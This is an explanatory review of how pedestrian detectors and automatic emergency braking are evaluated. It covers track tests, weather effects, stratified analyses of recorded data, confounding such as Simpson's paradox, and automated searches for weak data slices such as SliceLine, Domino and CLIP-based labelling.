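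In a track test, the car, light and weather are real, and only the pedestrian is artificial. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. Each car approached a crossing dummy at 40 km/h in the dark. They combined three levels of road lighting with four outfits for the dummy and two crossing directions, and ran each combination up to three times. They also tested the cars with high beams on when the dummy wore black.

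The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in one of its 53 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), gives the Honda's and Mazda's average speed reduction before impact on low beams, where 100% means the car stopped in time. The strips were reflective bands on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person.

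| Car and road lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The effect of light depends on the clothing. Averaged over the four outfits, the Honda's speed reduction is 0% without road lighting, 26% at 10 lux and 25% at 20 lux. These averages seem to show that light beyond 10 lux makes no difference, but it does for both black and white clothing. Varying the light only for a dummy in black would have missed the complete failure with reflective strips, and using only white clothing would have made 20 lux look worse than 10.

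That last result may be due to chance. Each figure in the table combines at most six runs, so two complete failures could account for the gap between 95% and 62%. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests because the sample was small. The failure with the strips is much more convincing, since neither car slowed at any light level.

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, describes a similar experiment with four other cars and the fluorescent, reflective clothing that road workers wear. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

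| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four (of 20) | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In the bottom row, darkness has a large effect and clothing has almost none. High-visibility clothing seemed to hurt the Accord's performance at night and help the Malibu's, and these effects cancelled out. Five runs are too few to be sure of either effect. If clothing made no difference to the Accord, its two successes would both fall under the same type of clothing 44% of the time. The CR-V's failures with reflective clothing make a real weakness in the Accord more likely, but the CR-V is a different Honda model.

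In daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Tesla gave a warning all five times but never applied its automatic brakes. The test driver released the accelerator after each warning, and the car's regenerative braking, which recharges the battery, slowed it enough to avoid three collisions. The result therefore depends on the test procedure as well as the car.

AAA used the same night-time scenario in 2019, when earlier versions of these four models hit the dummy in all 16 runs. The rise from no avoided collisions to 12 in 20 runs is good evidence of progress. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that only four of the first 23 vehicles in its night test earned the top grade. IIHS (2026) now requires a good rating for pedestrian crash prevention before a car can win its highest award, which 45 models had earned by March.

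In October, IIHS (2026) published its first ratings for cargo vans and heavy pickups, which show that darkness isn't always the hardest condition. Several of the vehicles, including the Ford F-350 and Ram 3500, had more trouble in the daytime test with a child than in the nighttime test with an adult. In some runs, the system detected the child at a distance but lost it as the vehicle got closer, perhaps because the sensors sit high behind a tall bonnet. Some vehicles also did worse at the slowest test speed than at higher speeds.

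These ratings don't isolate the effect of the child's height, because speed, occlusion and light change too. According to IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, the child runs out from behind parked vehicles in daylight, while the adult walks across in the dark. To find the cause, the manufacturer would have to test the child dummy without the parked vehicles, and then an adult dummy in the child's place.

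### How well the results predict performance on the road

Crash records and track tests both suggest that automatic emergency braking protects pedestrians less well in the dark. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk* found that cars that brake automatically for pedestrians had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. In the track tests described in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, performance generally declined enough in the dark to lower a top-rated car's daytime grade by one level with high beams and two with low beams. The exception was the Volkswagen Taos, which uses only radar. It performed about the same by day and at night, as expected of a sensor that doesn't need light, but it was the worst performer by day.

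This agreement concerns only which condition is worse, not how often crashes happen. Kidd and Spivey also warn that standard dummies may lead manufacturers to design systems too narrowly around them. In the regular IIHS test, the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. The CR-V had earned the second-highest rating in the earlier night-time version of that test, yet it didn't slow at all for a dummy in a reflective jacket.

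The evidence for simulation is weaker. Vassilev and colleagues made a limited set of recordings with a camera on a real car and report that performance declined as the simulations predicted. They call this a qualitative check, so it can't show whether detectors that recognise a sign at 12 metres in the simulator would also recognise it at 12 metres on the road. The detectors had learned from ordinary photographs, but in the baseline test, with clear weather and an unobstructed view, they still recognised the simulated sign in good time. The simulator's graphics alone therefore don't explain the failures, though the way it renders fog or rain might. The same doubt applies to SMIRK, whose safety case relies on simulated images.

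*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which people compared two kinds of artificial fog at matched visibilities from 20 to 80 metres. It examines detection performance separately, because a detector's score can't measure how realistic an image looks. People's judgments of realism can't show how well a detector will perform either, because people may find an image convincing even if it lacks the fine noise or glare that causes a detector to fail.

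A more direct check is to repeat a few of the simulated conditions on a track or in real weather, with the same camera, objects and distances. Suppose the simulator predicts that fog with a visibility of 50 metres lowers recall from 95% to 90%, but real fog of that density lowers it to 75%. The developer can't use the simulated curve as evidence that the detector meets its acceptance threshold, though the simulator may still help identify conditions to test. If the simulated and real results match in several conditions, including some combinations such as fog at night, the developer has a reason to trust the simulator for the conditions in between.

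## Recorded data sorted by condition

An analyst can take an existing collection of labelled images or laser scans recorded on the road and sort it by what the annotators noted about each object, such as distance or occlusion. This doesn't require a test track, and every input is real, whereas controlled experiments leave some doubt about whether artificial fog or a crash-test dummy is realistic enough. The drawback is that other conditions aren't held constant. For example, hidden pedestrians tend to be farther away than visible ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of occlusion from that of distance.

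### Which pedestrians a benchmark counts

Researchers usually compare pedestrian detectors on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, which contains pedestrians whose boxes are at least 50 pixels tall and who are at least 65% visible. The subset would include a fully visible adult 80 metres away, but it can leave out a person standing right in front of the car if more than 35% of their body is hidden.

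Feifel and colleagues instead sort the pedestrians into five categories, using labels that assign every pixel to a class, such as car or person, and every person pixel to an individual. If a pedestrian's own pixels fill less than 60% of the box, they check whether the environment (such as a parked car or sign), other people, or both are hiding the rest. They count everyone else as clearly visible and split them into foreground and background at the 190-pixel line based on stopping distance. The validation set has 348 pedestrians in the foreground, 1,269 in the background, 364 hidden by the environment, 438 hidden by a crowd and 130 hidden by both.

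The published formulas don't quite produce these categories. Read literally, the rule for "both" covers everyone who meets the rule for environment or crowd, which would leave those two categories empty. A developer who uses the categories should therefore work from the published code.

The metric is a version of the log-average miss rate, the standard score in this field. The analyst lowers the detector's confidence threshold until it produces a set number of false alarms per image, and notes the miss rate. After doing this for nine levels, from 0.01 to 1 false alarms per image, the analyst takes the geometric mean. The filtered version uses only the misses in one category:

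filtered log-average miss rate = exp((1/9) × sum over the nine levels of ln(miss rate in the category)).

A geometric mean gives extra weight to low values. Miss rates of 1% and 25% have an ordinary average of 13% but a geometric mean of 5%. The category results therefore don't add up to the overall score.

A variant counts only "ghost detections", false alarms with no pedestrian nearby. Feifel and colleagues argue that these disturb a car much more than a duplicate or badly sized box around a real person. They trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four designs. The table gives the average score for each design, with a 95% interval in the last column.

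| Design | "Reasonable" subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 1.6% (1.2 to 2.0) |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 10.4% | 4.7% | 2.8% (2.5 to 3.1) |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% | 2.2% (1.9 to 2.4) |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 12.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% (1.2 to 2.5) |

The designs rank in the same order on the "reasonable" subset as in the background, because distant pedestrians dominate the subset. In the last column, FPN-ResNet-50 moves from last to second and MDLA-UP-34 from second to last. BGC-HRNet-w32 is best throughout, so the choice of metric would matter only to a developer who couldn't use that design, perhaps because it was too slow for the car's computer. The intervals reflect variation between training runs, but not variation in which 348 people happened to be in the foreground.

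At the lowest confidence threshold, 37 of the 44 detectors found all 348 foreground pedestrians, and the other seven missed one each. By the zero-failure formula, finding all 348 shows with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 0.9%. Lowering the threshold also produces more ghost detections. When Feifel and colleagues set each detector's threshold just low enough to minimise foreground misses, even the best detector produced 0.48 ghost detections per image. At ten images per second, the tracking software would have to filter out about five every second. The team chose these thresholds using the same 348 pedestrians, so a safety case would need to confirm the thresholds on new data.

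The foreground category also leaves out some nearby people, because it contains only clearly visible ones. A child stepping out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead would count as hidden by the environment. A pedestrian so close that the edge of the image cuts off part of the body could too. A developer of an emergency brake would want a separate miss rate for people who are both near and partly hidden.

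### How camera and lidar detectors differ

When recordings come with many annotations, an analyst can ask which condition matters most. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, used nuScenes, a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. They grouped objects by each of 22 properties in turn and measured the range in recall:

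*R* = highest recall in any group − lowest recall in any group.

The size of the object's box had the largest effect: recall rose from zero for the smallest boxes to almost 90% for larger ones. The direction an object faced changed recall by about 20 percentage points, and objects seen from the side were the hardest to find. *R* depends on only two groups, so a small group with an unlucky score can inflate it. Ponn and colleagues therefore dropped groups of 100 objects or fewer. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the rarest conditions from the comparison.

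*Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) tested how well three camera detectors and three that use lidar find pedestrians in the nuScenes dataset. Lidar sensors measure distances with laser pulses. A detection counted as correct if it was within 2 metres of the pedestrian's true position. The camera detectors found 52% to 57% of pedestrians, and the lidar detectors found 63% to 85%.

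Their first measure, Kendall's tau, compares pedestrians in pairs. For distance, a pair agrees if the detector found the farther pedestrian and missed the nearer one, and disagrees if it did the opposite. In its basic form,

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

A negative tau means that recall tends to fall with distance. Tau misses relationships that rise and then fall, so Kuznietsov and colleagues also calculated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

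mutual information = sum over all *x* and *y* of P(*x*, *y*) × log(P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))),

where *x* is the condition and *y* is whether the detector found the pedestrian. It is zero only if the two are independent. The direction a pedestrian faced had relatively high mutual information but little correlation by tau. This is what one would expect if detectors do well on front and back views and badly on side views, as Ponn and colleagues found.

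Distance and apparent size affected the camera detectors more than the lidar detectors, while movement affected the lidar detectors more. The lidar detectors missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were walking. Occlusion worsened detection for both, somewhat more for cameras. These results suggest that a camera could help detect the still pedestrians that lidar tends to miss, if they are close. To confirm this, a developer would have to count how many of the lidar's misses the camera detects.

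Both measures cover one condition at a time. To consider several together, Kuznietsov and colleagues trained a random forest, a model built from many decision trees, to predict from the conditions whether a detector would find each pedestrian. They then calculated how much each condition contributed to each prediction. For the lidar detector PointPillars, movement had seemed important on its own but contributed little in the forest, where the length of the pedestrian's bounding box contributed most. This may be because a person in mid-stride has a longer box. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that equally accurate forests could give the conditions different contributions, so the ranking doesn't show what causes the misses.

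### Why weather can appear not to matter

Weather had only a small effect in the study by Kuznietsov and colleagues, and rain was the least influential property in the forest that Ponn and colleagues trained. But haze and fog clearly reduced performance in the controlled experiments in the previous section. The results differ mainly because the nuScenes recordings contain almost no bad weather. In the part that Kuznietsov and colleagues used, visibility never fell below 6.3 km, whereas fog usually means less than 0.5 km. Rain never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour, and heavy rain starts at about 6 mm per hour. The finding therefore applies to light rain and clear air, and is not evidence that a detector works in fog.

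There were also few independent weather readings, because the roughly 6,000 samples come from 150 scenes of 20 seconds and the recorded weather doesn't change within a scene. Among the environmental conditions, wind direction and time of day had the most influence on the lidar detectors' false alarms. Wind is unlikely to make a detector report a pedestrian who isn't there. With so few scenes, wind direction may simply have been a proxy for the streets where false alarms were common.

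Results differ on recordings made in real fog. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019) describes data recorded over 10,000 km of winter driving in northern Europe, and tests detectors trained only on clear-weather data. The table gives their average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, for the cars that are easiest to see.

| Sensor | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 73 | 68 | 29 |
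| Camera | 85 | 88 | 88 |
| Radar | 10 | 17 | 16 |

Lidar performance drops in fog because the droplets reflect the laser pulses. According to *Fog-FWL* (2026), the usual method of picking out peaks in the reflected signal discards most returns from objects in dense fog.

The camera's slight improvement in fog may come from a change in traffic. The same researchers point out that traffic changes with the weather. With fewer cars on the road or longer gaps between them, fewer cars are hidden. The camera's score rose more, from 68 to 75, for a set that includes harder cars, which fits this explanation. When the researchers filled a test chamber with fog, the camera image lost information as visibility fell.

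### A trend that reverses

A confounder is a second property that affects the result and also varies with the condition under study. A strong confounder can reverse a trend. Suppose a developer has 1,000 annotated pedestrians in clear weather and 1,000 in fog. Most of the pedestrians in fog are near the car, perhaps because the annotators could not see anyone farther away.

| | Found in clear weather | Found in fog |
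|---|---|---|
| Near | 190 of 200 (95%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Far | 560 of 800 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 750 of 1,000 (75%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |

Recall is 5 points lower in fog than in clear weather for near pedestrians and 20 points lower for far ones. Overall recall is still 7 points higher in fog, because 80% of the foggy cases are near pedestrians, which are easier to detect. With near and far pedestrians weighted equally, recall is 82.5% in clear weather and 70% in fog.

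This is Simpson's paradox, which *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) defines for continuous trends. In detection, average recall would rise with fog density, but at every fixed distance it would fall or stay level as the fog got denser.

Comparing two models on the same test set is safer than comparing them on different ones, because the mix of cases is identical. If one model has higher recall in every stratum, it also has higher recall overall. But the model that scores better overall can still be worse on most cases. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) gives an example in which the model with the lower overall score is better on 99% of the data.

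Stratifying by distance solves the problem only if distance is the only confounder. Fenton, Neil and Constantinou (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox and the implications for medical trials*, show that adding one more variable could in theory reverse the result in every stratum, however many variables the analyst has already included. They do not show that this is likely. To reverse a large difference, the missing variable would have to be strongly related to both the condition and the misses. A reviewer who suspects such a variable should be able to name it and ask for the data.

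### Comparing like with like

Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) had to rule out a confounder of this kind in *Occlusion for Free*. They wanted to tell from a single camera image whether a detected pedestrian is partly hidden. Their method multiplies the height of the pedestrian's box by a neural network's estimate of the distance to the nearest surface inside it. If a van hides the pedestrian's legs, the nearest surface is the van, so the product is unusually low.

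In KITTI, the occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and the visible ones 13.2 metres, so a score that only measured distance would have seemed to detect occlusion. Onyenweaku and colleagues repeated the comparison within distance bands. The table gives each measure's AUROC for ranking heavily occluded pedestrians against fully visible ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Distance | Heavily occluded pedestrians | Their score | Distance alone |
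|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 10 | 0.917 | 0.594 |
| 10 to 20 m | 55 | 0.894 | 0.457 |
| Over 20 m | 41 | 0.925 | 0.469 |
| All distances | 107 | 0.909 | 0.624 |

Within each distance band, distance is close to useless, while their score works about as well as before. This is good evidence that the score responds to occlusion, although the nearest band, which matters most for braking, has only ten heavily occluded people. The table also covers only pedestrians the detector found. The detector missed 27% of those labelled largely occluded and 3% of the visible ones. Some of that gap could be due to distance, and comparing miss rates within the same bands would show how much.

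Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, used a similar check on a much larger scale, testing eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians with annotated joints. On average, the miss rate was 21 percentage points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12 points higher for a joint in the arm or shoulder, and 5 points higher for a facial feature. The miss rate for people seen from the side, as when crossing the road, was 3 points higher than for people facing the car and 6 points higher than for people facing away. To see whether size explained the differences, they repeated the analysis with only the taller half of the boxes. The average gaps for leg position, arm position and viewing direction changed by less than 1.5 points.

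The result for legs is consistent with Burton and colleagues' network, which had learned to detect lower bodies. However, people with hidden ankles usually have hidden knees too, so more of the body is likely to be out of sight than when only an eye is hidden. Controlling for box height doesn't address this. A fairer test would compare people with the same share of the body hidden, some with their legs hidden and others with their upper body hidden.

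Holding a second property constant isn't always right, as research on snow shows. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) grouped lidar scans by the amount of falling snow and found that detectors recognised cars better as the snow got heavier. Removing the snowflakes from the scans improved the scores in one of their two datasets, but the upward trend remained in both. The cars in heavier snow were not significantly closer, but they returned more laser points. A layer of snow makes a car bulkier and scatters light back to the sensor from angles at which smooth paint would reflect it away.

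If the snowfall puts the layer of snow on the cars, the extra points are part of the effect of snowy weather, although Yang and Bos call the number of points a confounder. A developer should include that effect when measuring how well the detector finds snow-covered cars, but remove it for a car that has just left a garage. Falling flakes interfere with detecting that car, but it has no layer of snow. The developer can't assume that either result holds for pedestrians, whom Yang and Bos plan to study next.

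*How Hard is Snow?* (Tang, Sedwards and colleagues, 2025) compared snowy drives with clear ones. For each of 74 snowy drives from one of the datasets that Yang and Bos used, Tang and colleagues looked for a clear drive on the same road in the same period. For 21 of the snowy drives no close match existed, so they used a clear drive from a similar place, such as another car park, or one with similar road users. A detector trained on clear weather had an average precision of 73.5 on the clear drives and 64.2 on the snowy ones. One trained on snow scored 69.2 on the clear drives and 67.4 on the snowy ones, so much of the gap was due to unfamiliarity with snow. This is compatible with the trend that Yang and Bos found, because they compared heavy snow with light snow, not with clear weather.

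### Thin strata and missing labels

Even a large dataset can contain few examples of a rare condition. The 10,000 km of winter driving produced 1.4 million images, and the researchers labelled every hundredth one. About 1,000 of the labelled images show dense fog. These were taken ten seconds apart, so they represent less than three hours of driving and probably only a few separate banks of fog. Also sorting the images by distance and occlusion would leave many cells almost empty.

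The labels also limit which questions an analyst can answer. KITTI has only three broad occlusion levels, so an analyst can't use them to find the point at which a detector begins to fail. K-Radar, another driving dataset, labels the type of weather, but *RAF* (2026) notes that this doesn't show how badly the weather affected the camera image. The paper therefore sorts the 58 recordings again by inspecting the images. Nothing obscured the view in 21 of them. Snow, rain or fog covered the whole image in 9, and the other 28 were mixed. Ponn and colleagues found that glare had little effect, but their images contained no very strong glare.

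False alarms are harder to sort than misses, because annotators label attributes such as posture and occlusion only for real pedestrians. Kuznietsov and colleagues could sort false alarms only by weather, time, location and the properties of the detector's box. A plot of recall by posture or occlusion therefore often has no matching plot of false alarms.

A plot of recorded data can't show the effect of a condition that never varies in the recordings. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained a detector on KITTI, which was recorded on German roads. Its mean average precision was 0.88 on other KITTI images but 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos. A detector trained on CityPersons reached 0.74 on the Lagos images. The collections differ in camera, traffic and annotation as well as place, so the cause of the drop is unclear. No way of sorting the KITTI images would have revealed the drop, so a developer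 who wants to use the detector in Lagos needs labelled recordings from there.

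## Searches for weak strata

Even a short list of conditions produces more combinations than an engineer can plot and inspect. Nine yes-or-no properties give 18 single strata and 144 pairs. A program can check them all and report those where the model performs worst. If nobody has labelled the conditions, other programs can group the inputs by how a neural network represents them, but a person then has to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

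### Ranking combinations of labelled conditions

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, search tables in which each row is a test case and each column a condition. Ranking strata by error rate alone would favour tiny strata that happen to contain only errors. Their program, also called SliceLine, therefore uses a score that trades error against size:

score = *α* × (stratum error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − *α*) × (all cases / cases in stratum − 1).

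The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more importance to the error rate. The whole test set scores 0, and SliceLine reports a chosen number of the highest-scoring strata with scores above 0. In the earlier day-and-night example, 5% of pedestrians appear at night, and the detector misses 40% of these, compared with 2.95% of pedestrians overall. With *α* = 0.95, the night stratum scores 0.95 × 12.6 − 0.05 × 19 = 11.0.

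This score penalizes rare conditions. With *α* = 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments, a stratum that holds 10% of the cases needs an error rate about 1.5 times the average to score above zero, and one that holds 1% needs 6.2 times the average. With *α* = 0.5, the default in the published algorithm, no stratum can score above zero, because it would have to contain more errors than the whole test set. SliceLine also skips strata below a minimum size, normally 1% of the cases and never fewer than 32. It would not report a condition that affects one pedestrian in 200, even if the detector missed every one of them. An engineer can test known dangerous conditions separately or lower the minimum, though lowering it made the search more than ten times slower on some datasets.

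The search starts with single conditions, then moves on to pairs, triples and so on. Adding a condition can only remove cases, so the numbers of cases and errors never rise, but the error rate can. A stratum with a low error rate may therefore contain a combination of conditions under which the model often fails. For this reason, SliceLine calculates the highest possible score for each combination and discards the combination only if that score is too low.

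Suppose a test has 10,000 pedestrians and 295 misses. The rain stratum has 400 pedestrians and 20 misses, and the child stratum has 300 pedestrians and 15 misses. "Children in rain" then has at most 300 pedestrians and 15 misses. Its score can't exceed −0.96 at any size from the minimum of 100 up to 300, so SliceLine drops it and every narrower combination within it without evaluating any cases. SliceLine also drops combinations that can't score higher than the lowest-scoring entry on the current list of top strata.

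This pruning removes only combinations that can't qualify, so the search returns the true worst strata for the given labels, down to the chosen depth. In a dataset with 192 million rows, only 209 of 75.6 million feature values reached the minimum size, and searching combinations of up to six values took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos independently repeated the experiments and got matching results.

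### Grouping inputs that have no labels

Photographs rarely come with a table of conditions. The method that d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Spotlight* uses the final hidden layer of the network under test, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its answer. Similar inputs tend to produce similar numbers, so each input can serve as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The Spotlight method looks for a region of this space where the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, is high on average. Each input counts with a weight that falls with distance from the region's centre:

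weight = max(1 − *τ* × distance², 0),

where *τ* sets how narrow the region is. For images, the weights must add up to about 2% of the dataset, which stops the region from shrinking to a handful of errors. To find another region, the program reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

For a model that classifies faces by gender, the method found regions made up of side views, young children and shadowed faces. For a model that rates product reviews, it found reviews in Spanish, which the model, trained only on English, classified as negative. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues recognised images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but they had no expertise in radiology and could not tell what the other regions meant.

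*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) automates the description of weak strata. It uses networks such as CLIP, which are trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its matching text similar lists of numbers. The method clusters images by these numbers, the model's answers and the correct answers, then looks for text whose numbers are close to those of each cluster. In 1,235 trials with a known weak stratum, it found the stratum in 36% of trials, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named it exactly in 35% of trials. *CB-SLICE* (2026) instead builds its groups from named concepts, to make them easier to interpret.

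A plausible description of where a model fails can still be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to look at groups of images that an object detector often got wrong and describe where it fails. They checked 180 descriptions by comparing the detector's accuracy on up to 40 new images that matched each description with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same object. People were right more often when the groups came from DOMINO or a similar method than when they saw a random selection of errors. However, descriptions that fitted more of a group's images were not significantly more likely to be right, and different people often described the same group differently. The check is rough, since an accuracy of 70% on 40 images has a 95% interval from 55% to 82%.

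### Labelling images automatically

Another approach is to create the missing table. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, have a language model label the data according to any condition that the user describes in words. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, start from the ODD, so that every stratum they find corresponds to something a safety engineer has already named. For pedestrian detection, the method works as follows:

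1. Engineers list the conditions and their possible values, such as age (young or adult), clothing colour (bright or dark) and blur (yes or no).
2. A program cuts each pedestrian out of the image, and CLIP chooses the value that best fits the cut-out.
3. People check 60 cut-outs for each label to estimate its precision, the share that really have the property.
4. SliceLine ranks single conditions and pairs, once by the observed error rates and once by rates corrected for wrong labels.
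5. The program merges the two lists and removes any stratum whose labels are too unreliable to correct.

The correction is necessary because wrong labels mix the strata. Let *p* be the precision of the label "has the property" and *q* the precision of the label "lacks the property". If the true error rates are *e*₁ with the property and *e*₀ without it, the observed rates are

rate with the label = *p* × *e*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *e*₀,

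rate without the label = (1 − *q*) × *e*₁ + *q* × *e*₀.

Solving the two equations for *e*₁ gives

*e*₁ = (*q* × rate with the label − (1 − *p*) × rate without the label) / (*p* + *q* − 1).

Suppose the precisions are 0.8 for cases with the label and 0.9 for cases without it, and the model fails on 30% of the first group and 10% of the second. The true error rate in the stratum is then (0.9 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.10) / 0.7, or about 36%, and the rate outside it is about 7%. The model therefore fails five times as often in the stratum as outside it, rather than three times as often. The corrected rate also depends on how precisely the label precision was measured. If 48 of 60 checked labels are right, the interval around 0.8 runs from 0.68 to 0.88, and the corrected rate could be from 33% to 41%, even before allowing for sampling error in the other figures.

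Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled by people. The model under test had to recognise that each picture showed a person. It was right 94.4% of the time, but often classified people in hats as "artifact". The table compares the error rates in four strata, treating the human labels as correct.

| Stratum | True rate | Observed with CLIP labels | Corrected |
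|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, female | 69% | 38% | 61% |
| Hat, no beard | 51% | 33% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 50% | 34% | 54% |
| Hat, not smiling | 45% | 36% | 60% |

The search's top seven strata included the six that rank highest with human labels. The corrected rates for these seven differ from the true rates by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for the uncorrected rates. Six of the seven corrected rates are too high. They are accurate enough for deciding what to investigate, but not for comparing with an acceptance threshold.

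On the same photographs, DOMINO's top group contained 64% of the model's errors, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Spotlight's top group had an error rate of 92% but no description. Neither group overlapped much with the worst strata based on the human labels. Gannamaneni and colleagues reasonably conclude that a developer would find it hard to act on such groups. But the comparison favours their method, because it doesn't count weaknesses found outside the listed conditions.

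### When the labels and the model fail on the same images

The correction assumes independence, meaning that within a stratum the model fails equally often on the cases CLIP labelled correctly and on those it labelled incorrectly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this isn't always true. They derived extra terms that would fix the formula, but left them out because estimating them takes too much human labelling.

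The corrected miss rate can be well below the true rate when CLIP and the detector fail on the same images. Suppose CLIP recognises 800 of 1,000 children and fails on the other 200, whose images are dark. The detector misses 25% of the children that CLIP recognised and 60% of the rest, so it misses 32% of all the children. If the label precisions are again 0.8 and 0.9, and the detector misses 5% of adults, the observed miss rates are 21% with the label "child" and 10.5% without it. The formula then gives 24% for children instead of the true 32%. In simulations with 200,000 artificial cases, Gannamaneni and colleagues found only corrections that were close to the truth or too high, which they consider the safer error.

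Labels that carry little information also cause problems, because *p* + *q* − 1 is then close to zero and the formula magnifies every error in its inputs. The next table gives a single-condition stratum from each of the three street and railway datasets searched.

| Dataset | Stratum | Corrected error rate | Average error rate | *p* + *q* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | Not blurry | 12.6% | 5.7% | 0.19 |
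| Cityscapes | Dark skin | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.50 |
| RailSem19 | Young | 86.6% | 64.4% | 0.39 |

On BDD100k, the five worst strata all include the condition "not blurry", which is odd because blurred pedestrians should be harder to detect. The observed error rates, calculated backwards from the published figures, were about 7% for cut-outs labelled sharp and 5% for those labelled blurry. The correction widened this gap from 2 percentage points to almost 11. With about 2,240 pedestrians, the margin of error on the observed gap is about 2 points, so the true gap could be close to zero.

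One RailSem19 stratum, young people with dark skin, has a corrected error rate of 100%. The published difference from the average implies a rate of about 110%, which is impossible, so it seems the value in the table was capped. For pairs of conditions, the method in effect divides by both denominators, here 0.39 and 0.45, which amplifies errors in the inputs even more than for a single condition.

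All five of the worst strata in Cityscapes include dark skin. It would be serious if the model did worse on dark-skinned pedestrians, but only 55% of the pedestrians whom CLIP labelled as dark-skinned had dark skin. Gannamaneni and colleagues also note that the dataset has many grey-toned scenes. CLIP may label a person standing in shadow as dark-skinned, and the model may miss that person because of the shadow. To separate the effect of skin colour from that of shadow, people could label both skin colour and lighting for a few hundred pedestrians, then compare error rates between skin colours under the same light.

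### Choosing test images by risk

A search can also help engineers choose which images to examine when they can't examine them all. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) describes a method for this, called RISC. Engineers use a language model to suggest dangerous conditions, then pick the ones they can detect with little effort. Each condition's weight increases with the harm a miss could cause, how common the condition is, how hard pedestrians are to detect in it, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. An image's risk score is the sum of the weights of its conditions, and engineers examine the images with the highest scores.

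Hüger applied this to 1,000 street images, using weights such as 0.23 for a pedestrian near or behind a vehicle, 0.19 for night and 0.15 for a small or distant pedestrian. Hüger measured success as the share of selected images that had at least one missed pedestrian and met at least one risk condition. This share was 34.0% for 200 random images and 98.5% for the 200 with the highest risk scores.

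Most of that rise comes from how Hüger defined success. Only the 366 of the 1,000 images that met a risk condition could count as successes, so a random sample could score no more than about 37% on average, even if the detector missed someone in every image. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 such images, and the detector missed a pedestrian in 68 of them, or roughly 93%. The fair comparison is between about 93% and 98.5%.

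The detector also did better on the selected images, missing 87.3% of the pedestrians compared with 95.5% in the random sample. Hüger explains that the selected images contain more pedestrians, and that the detector found someone in more of these images. The tags for small pedestrians, crowds and nearby vehicles come from the detector's output, so an image gets none of them if the detector finds nobody. Such images may contain the worst failures, but they tend to rank at the bottom.

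Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose a useful check on any such method. Test data chosen to expose weaknesses should at first lower measured performance, as it did in their tests on stop signs and railway tracks. The RISC selection fails this check on recall, which rose from 4.5% to 12.7%. A better trial would use a detector that rarely fails, tag the images without using that detector, and count missed pedestrians in every image.

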